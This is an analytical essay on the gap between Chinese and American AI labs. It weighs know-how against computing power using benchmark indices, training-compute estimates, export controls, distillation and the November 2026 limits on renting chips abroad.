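Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that some AI secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American labs protected their most important ideas so badly that China could soon obtain them. Amodei runs a company that wants stronger protection against Chinese rivals, and Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take a larger part in AI development, so both had reasons to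 stress the danger.

The claim about size is plausible. Tsinghua's fix for loss spikes took one line of code, and an engineer could explain Moonshot's QK-Clip in a few minutes. Secrets this short stay secret because people withhold them, not because they are hard to put into words, and they can spread without anyone stealing files or changing employers.

A secret's value depends on who receives it. Suppose a few lines of code reduce the compute needed for a training run by 10%. They would save a lab $100 million on a planned $1 billion run. They would have saved DeepSeek about $560,000 on V3's final run, which it estimated cost $5.576 million. The recipient also saves the time and compute it would have spent finding the method, which could be worth much more.

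A short technical secret is most useful to a lab that already has the other skills needed to train a large model. QK-Clip, which keeps attention scores from exploding, would be of little use to a team that had never trained a model large enough to have that problem. A lab with its own cluster and experienced engineers can test a rumour on a small model with little compute. Chinese labs have therefore become better able to use leaks as they have learned to train models on their own.

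Knowing what doesn't work can be just as valuable, and takes even fewer words to pass on. In 2024, one sentence from someone at OpenAI about how it had trained o1 could have saved other labs months of experiments. DeepSeek tried the popular guesses about o1 and failed, which suggests that it received no such tip. But a tip like that wouldn't show up in a list of authors or a court file.

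## Do Chinese labs trail for want of know-how or of computing power?

Chinese labs' best models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year on most broad measures. The labs have far less computing power, which probably explains more of the lag than missing know-how does. The two causes are hard to separate, because labs gain much of their know-how from experiments, which also use computing power.

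### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. A statistical model estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each AI model is, so the index can compare models that were given different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used a similar method to compare Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with earlier American and Chinese models.

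Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It measures a Chinese model's lag as the time since an American model first scored at least as high. The newest models in its data are from December 2025. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 144.6, about seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April.

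How far a single model lags is uncertain. Epoch's score for DeepSeek-V3.2 has a margin of error of about three points either way. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points correspond to about two and a half months of progress.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the report compared open and closed models, not China and the United States. At the usual pace of progress, models take about seven months to gain eight points. The gap in months can be smaller than that because a much better closed model widens the gap in points at once, while the gap in months grows only with the time it takes an open-weight model to match it. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American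 chips* put the Chinese lag at six and a half months.

Other evaluators report percentages, which make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a difference of 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Bloomberg's figure compares DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, with Anthropic's best score of 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A small percentage gap can still represent months of work if the leading models all do well on the test.

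The choice of tests also matters. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Tang Jie of Zhipu argues in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that American companies have not released many of their models, so the true gap may be widening.

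### Where the six-month and nine-month figures come from

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited Epoch AI for a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure appears to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measures only cybersecurity. In that field, GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag in general ability may be different.

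The nine-month figure is DeepSeek's forecast of how far behind it would be if it could no longer use distillation at all. DeepSeek estimates that it is now three to six months behind, the same range Mozilla gave for open-weight models in September. That may be why the press applied the forecast to Chinese models in general.

Tom's Hardware also lists scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In August, Artificial Analysis had given both GLM-5.3 and the older Kimi K3 a score of 60, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. It has since changed its method, so the lower score for Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show that Chinese models have got worse.

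### The largest Chinese and American runs

The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with figures calculated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token. Epoch labels its estimate for Grok 3 "likely" and its estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max "speculative".

| Model | Developer | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
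| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei (China) | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Usual rule |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan (China) | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Usual rule |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Usual rule |

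Kimi K3 may have used more compute than any other Chinese model. If Moonshot trained its 104 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens, as many as Meituan used, the run took about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would still be a sixteenth of Grok 3's compute. The American figures may also be out of date, because Epoch's table ends in December 2025 and has no estimates for most of the recent models from Anthropic and Google.

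Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that frontier training used hundreds of thousands of chips, while Huawei's published runs had used several thousand. Meituan has since narrowed that gap by using over 50,000 chips in the largest Chinese cluster, but those chips were slow. At a trillion tokens a day, the cluster would finish training LongCat-2.0 in 35 days. A run as large as Grok 3's would take it more than three years.

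No Chinese lab has publicly shown that it can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, or keep 100,000 chips working on one model. Some problems appear only at that size. Meta's engineers had to plan for a failure every 18 minutes on about 100,000 chips, and OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Meituan's run is good evidence that a Chinese lab can recover from failures on a very large cluster, but weaker evidence that it could keep a model stable through 35 times as much computation. Chinese engineers may well be able to do this, but few have had the chance to try.

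In a SemiAnalysis estimate cited by Qian, pre-training falls from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training rises from about 5% to 55%. If this is right, the most important experience Chinese labs lack may be with very large reinforcement learning runs.

### Models trained with similar compute

If Chinese labs lacked important know-how, their models should be worse than American models trained with the same amount of compute. Epoch's data include two models suited to this comparison, one from Alibaba and one from OpenAI, released within two weeks of each other in summer 2025. Epoch's estimates of their training compute are almost the same.

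| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Index score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 | 135.2–143.1 |

Alibaba's model scored nearly six points higher, although the margins of error overlap slightly. OpenAI gave gpt-oss away while selling better models, so it probably didn't use its best methods on gpt-oss. Alibaba may also have trained its model more specifically for the tests, or on answers from American models.

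The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 scored 136.5, while Grok 3 scored 138.7 with about 100 times as much compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok was probably inefficient for its size, so this comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's relative efficiency. Together, the two cases suggest that Chinese labs use the compute they have at least as well as some American labs. They can't show how Chinese labs compare with the best American ones, because those labs don't publish their compute.

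### Why Chinese labs have fewer chips

American export controls limit China's supply of chips. They led Nvidia to sell China weaker versions of its chips, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used, and later the H20. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too, and in July Nvidia said it would get licences to resume sales.

The other restrictions make it harder for China to produce its own chips. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, almost all of which come from the Dutch company ASML. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half the advanced chips from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, worked, compared with 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands more.

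Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. That ratio is about seven to one; 80,000 Hours gives roughly sixteen to one. Both ratios compare national totals, and a lab's own share can be very different. A count by location also misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

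China's total computing power would be enough for a few very large training runs if one lab could use all of it. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory do 10^28 operations a year, twenty times what it took to train Grok 4. But dozens of developers share these chips, use many of them to serve customers, and reach only a fraction of their peak speed in training.

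Chinese labs are also short of money. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, lacked compute because of both export controls and limited capital. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* cites an estimate by the bank UBS that China's internet leaders invested about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers did. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lifting the export controls would therefore reduce the gap in compute but not remove it.

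### Can followers make up the difference?

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with so much less compute might still catch up.

A lab short of compute could invent better methods. The shortage gives it reason to try risky ideas that save a lot of compute, while a lab planning an enormous run has more to lose if an idea fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more in larger runs. The richest labs can also hire the best people. Epoch reports that new researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

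Copying other labs' discoveries takes fewer resources than making them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with similar models within months, some using several times less compute. But even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Labs with more compute can also copy those with less, so a new method from DeepSeek may help a lab with ten times the compute just as much as it helps DeepSeek.

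Epoch's spending data support this argument. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If papers, rumours and former employees of other labs supplied complete recipes, the two companies could put nearly all their compute into the final runs. Access to other labs' discoveries has therefore not made experiments unnecessary. The data don't show how much compute goes to relearning what other labs already know, because some of the experiments presumably test the companies' own ideas.

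Epoch thinks distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers most, and guesses that it can cut the compute they need several-fold. In one of its examples, Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. It concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in compute without closing it, but calls its evidence limited.

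### How experiments turn compute into know-how

DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training shows how much compute it can take to gain a single piece of know-how. At half its measured speed, the company's Fire-Flyer cluster could run about 140 such tests in a year if it did nothing else. A lab with ten times the compute could run 1,400 of them, or 140 tests ten times as large.

Larger tests matter because small ones miss some faults. Moonshot found in a 53-billion-parameter test model that attention scores could grow large enough to risk destabilizing training, and developed QK-Clip to limit them before training K2. A lab with only enough compute for much smaller tests might not have discovered the problem until its full-scale run. Outsiders would then think its engineers lacked know-how, although the underlying cause was a shortage of compute.

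Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise go to research. Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI and other American companies devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, "whereas we are stretched thin". Mint reported that meeting delivery demands used most of his team's resources. Lin put the chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

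Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages make Chinese labs' disadvantage grow by slowing the repeated trials through which labs improve. It finds that the American lead is largest in coding agents and shows no sign of shrinking there.

Know-how can also make up for missing chips. Huawei raised its utilisation on Pangu Ultra MoE from 18.9% to 30.0%, equivalent to having 59% more chips. Zhipu reports that better engineering made its reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3 more than 2.3 times as fast. SemiAnalysis says GLM-5.3 uses the same pre-trained model as GLM-5.2, so Zhipu made this improvement without another pre-training run.

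Computing power and know-how can partly replace each other, so nobody can neatly divide the lag into months caused by each. A more useful question is what would happen if a lab's chip supply suddenly changed. The United States began to provide a test of this in late 2026.

### The 2026 limits on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, which American rules generally allowed. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that overseas data centres would need a licence to provide large amounts of this computing power to companies based in China. The rule took effect three days later. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, gives the threshold as the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

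At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about four months to complete DeepSeek-V3's pre-training and more than two years to complete a run of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese lab could still use a cluster below the threshold for many experiments, but not to train a new flagship model.

American labs strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so a delay could have either cause. The explanations predict different patterns.

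| What holds the labs back | Labs that should slip most | Releases that should slip first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of rented chips | Those that rent most abroad | New models that need a large pre-training run | After rented access ends |
| Loss of distillation | Those that relied most on American models' outputs | Updates to existing models | From autumn 2026 |
| Missing know-how | Those with the least experience of large runs | First attempts at a much larger size | Unrelated to either change |

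Chan makes a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects the defences against distillation to affect post-training sooner, and the limits on rental to have a major effect on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depended more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers did.

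By early December, the only missed release was Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The Business Times reports that the model was to have about 3 trillion parameters, and that the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, which one insider attributed partly to defences against distillation. In November, Zhipu did release GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The release of a smaller update while the larger model was late fits a shortage of compute better than a loss of distillation, but it also fits a lack of experience with 3-trillion-parameter models.

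Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, most recently K3 in July. A person with knowledge of its operations said that losing all its overseas chips could stretch the interval to a year or more, and that capacity within China could not fill the gap. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The company has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to SBS, and is looking for capacity in Europe. These moves show that Moonshot treats compute as a limit, but the longer interval is only a forecast, and the company has not yet missed a release date that outsiders know of.

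The rule has had little effect so far. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will consider each request separately. It is also too early for the rule to have changed the lag, since a model released in December would have begun training months earlier.

Comparing labs in 2027 should make the causes easier to separate. Moonshot is exposed to the loss of both rented chips and distillation. Meituan should be affected little by either, because it trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips and was not among the six firms that the FBI accused of distillation. DeepSeek is turning to Ascend chips but expects to suffer from the loss of distillation. If Moonshot slips while the other two keep pace, the loss of rented chips was probably the main cause. If DeepSeek slips too, the loss of distillation is more likely, unless the delay comes from DeepSeek's first pre-training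 run on Ascend. Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of know-how, because a lab that loses chips also runs fewer experiments.

### Does organisation matter as well?

Compute doesn't explain why some labs outperform others that have more of it. Chan says start-ups are especially short of compute, yet Moonshot, a start-up, made the Chinese model with the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. This may be partly because large companies have more customers to serve. Lin's remark suggests that a company with many chips can still have few left for research.

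In August, Lambert was puzzled that American companies couldn't pull away despite such a large lead in resources. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he writes that he doesn't think distillation is the major factor. His visits to Chinese labs had persuaded him that their engineers were unusually good at building language models. Bloomberg Intelligence also credits growing expertise and researchers' ability to adapt models to Chinese hardware.

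Some habits at these labs could save compute. They publish their methods, so one lab can avoid repeating another's experiments, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's work on model design. They also give students direct responsibility for large models. But visitors mostly see successful labs, and nobody has measured how much these habits contribute. Part of the culture may also result from the shortage of chips, which may have encouraged careful engineering.

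Culture might also explain why Chinese labs are weaker at opening new areas of research. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and Lambert found Chinese researchers less inclined to start new fields. Lin's account suggests a simpler reason, that a team that needs most of its chips to meet current demand has few left to test ideas that may not work.
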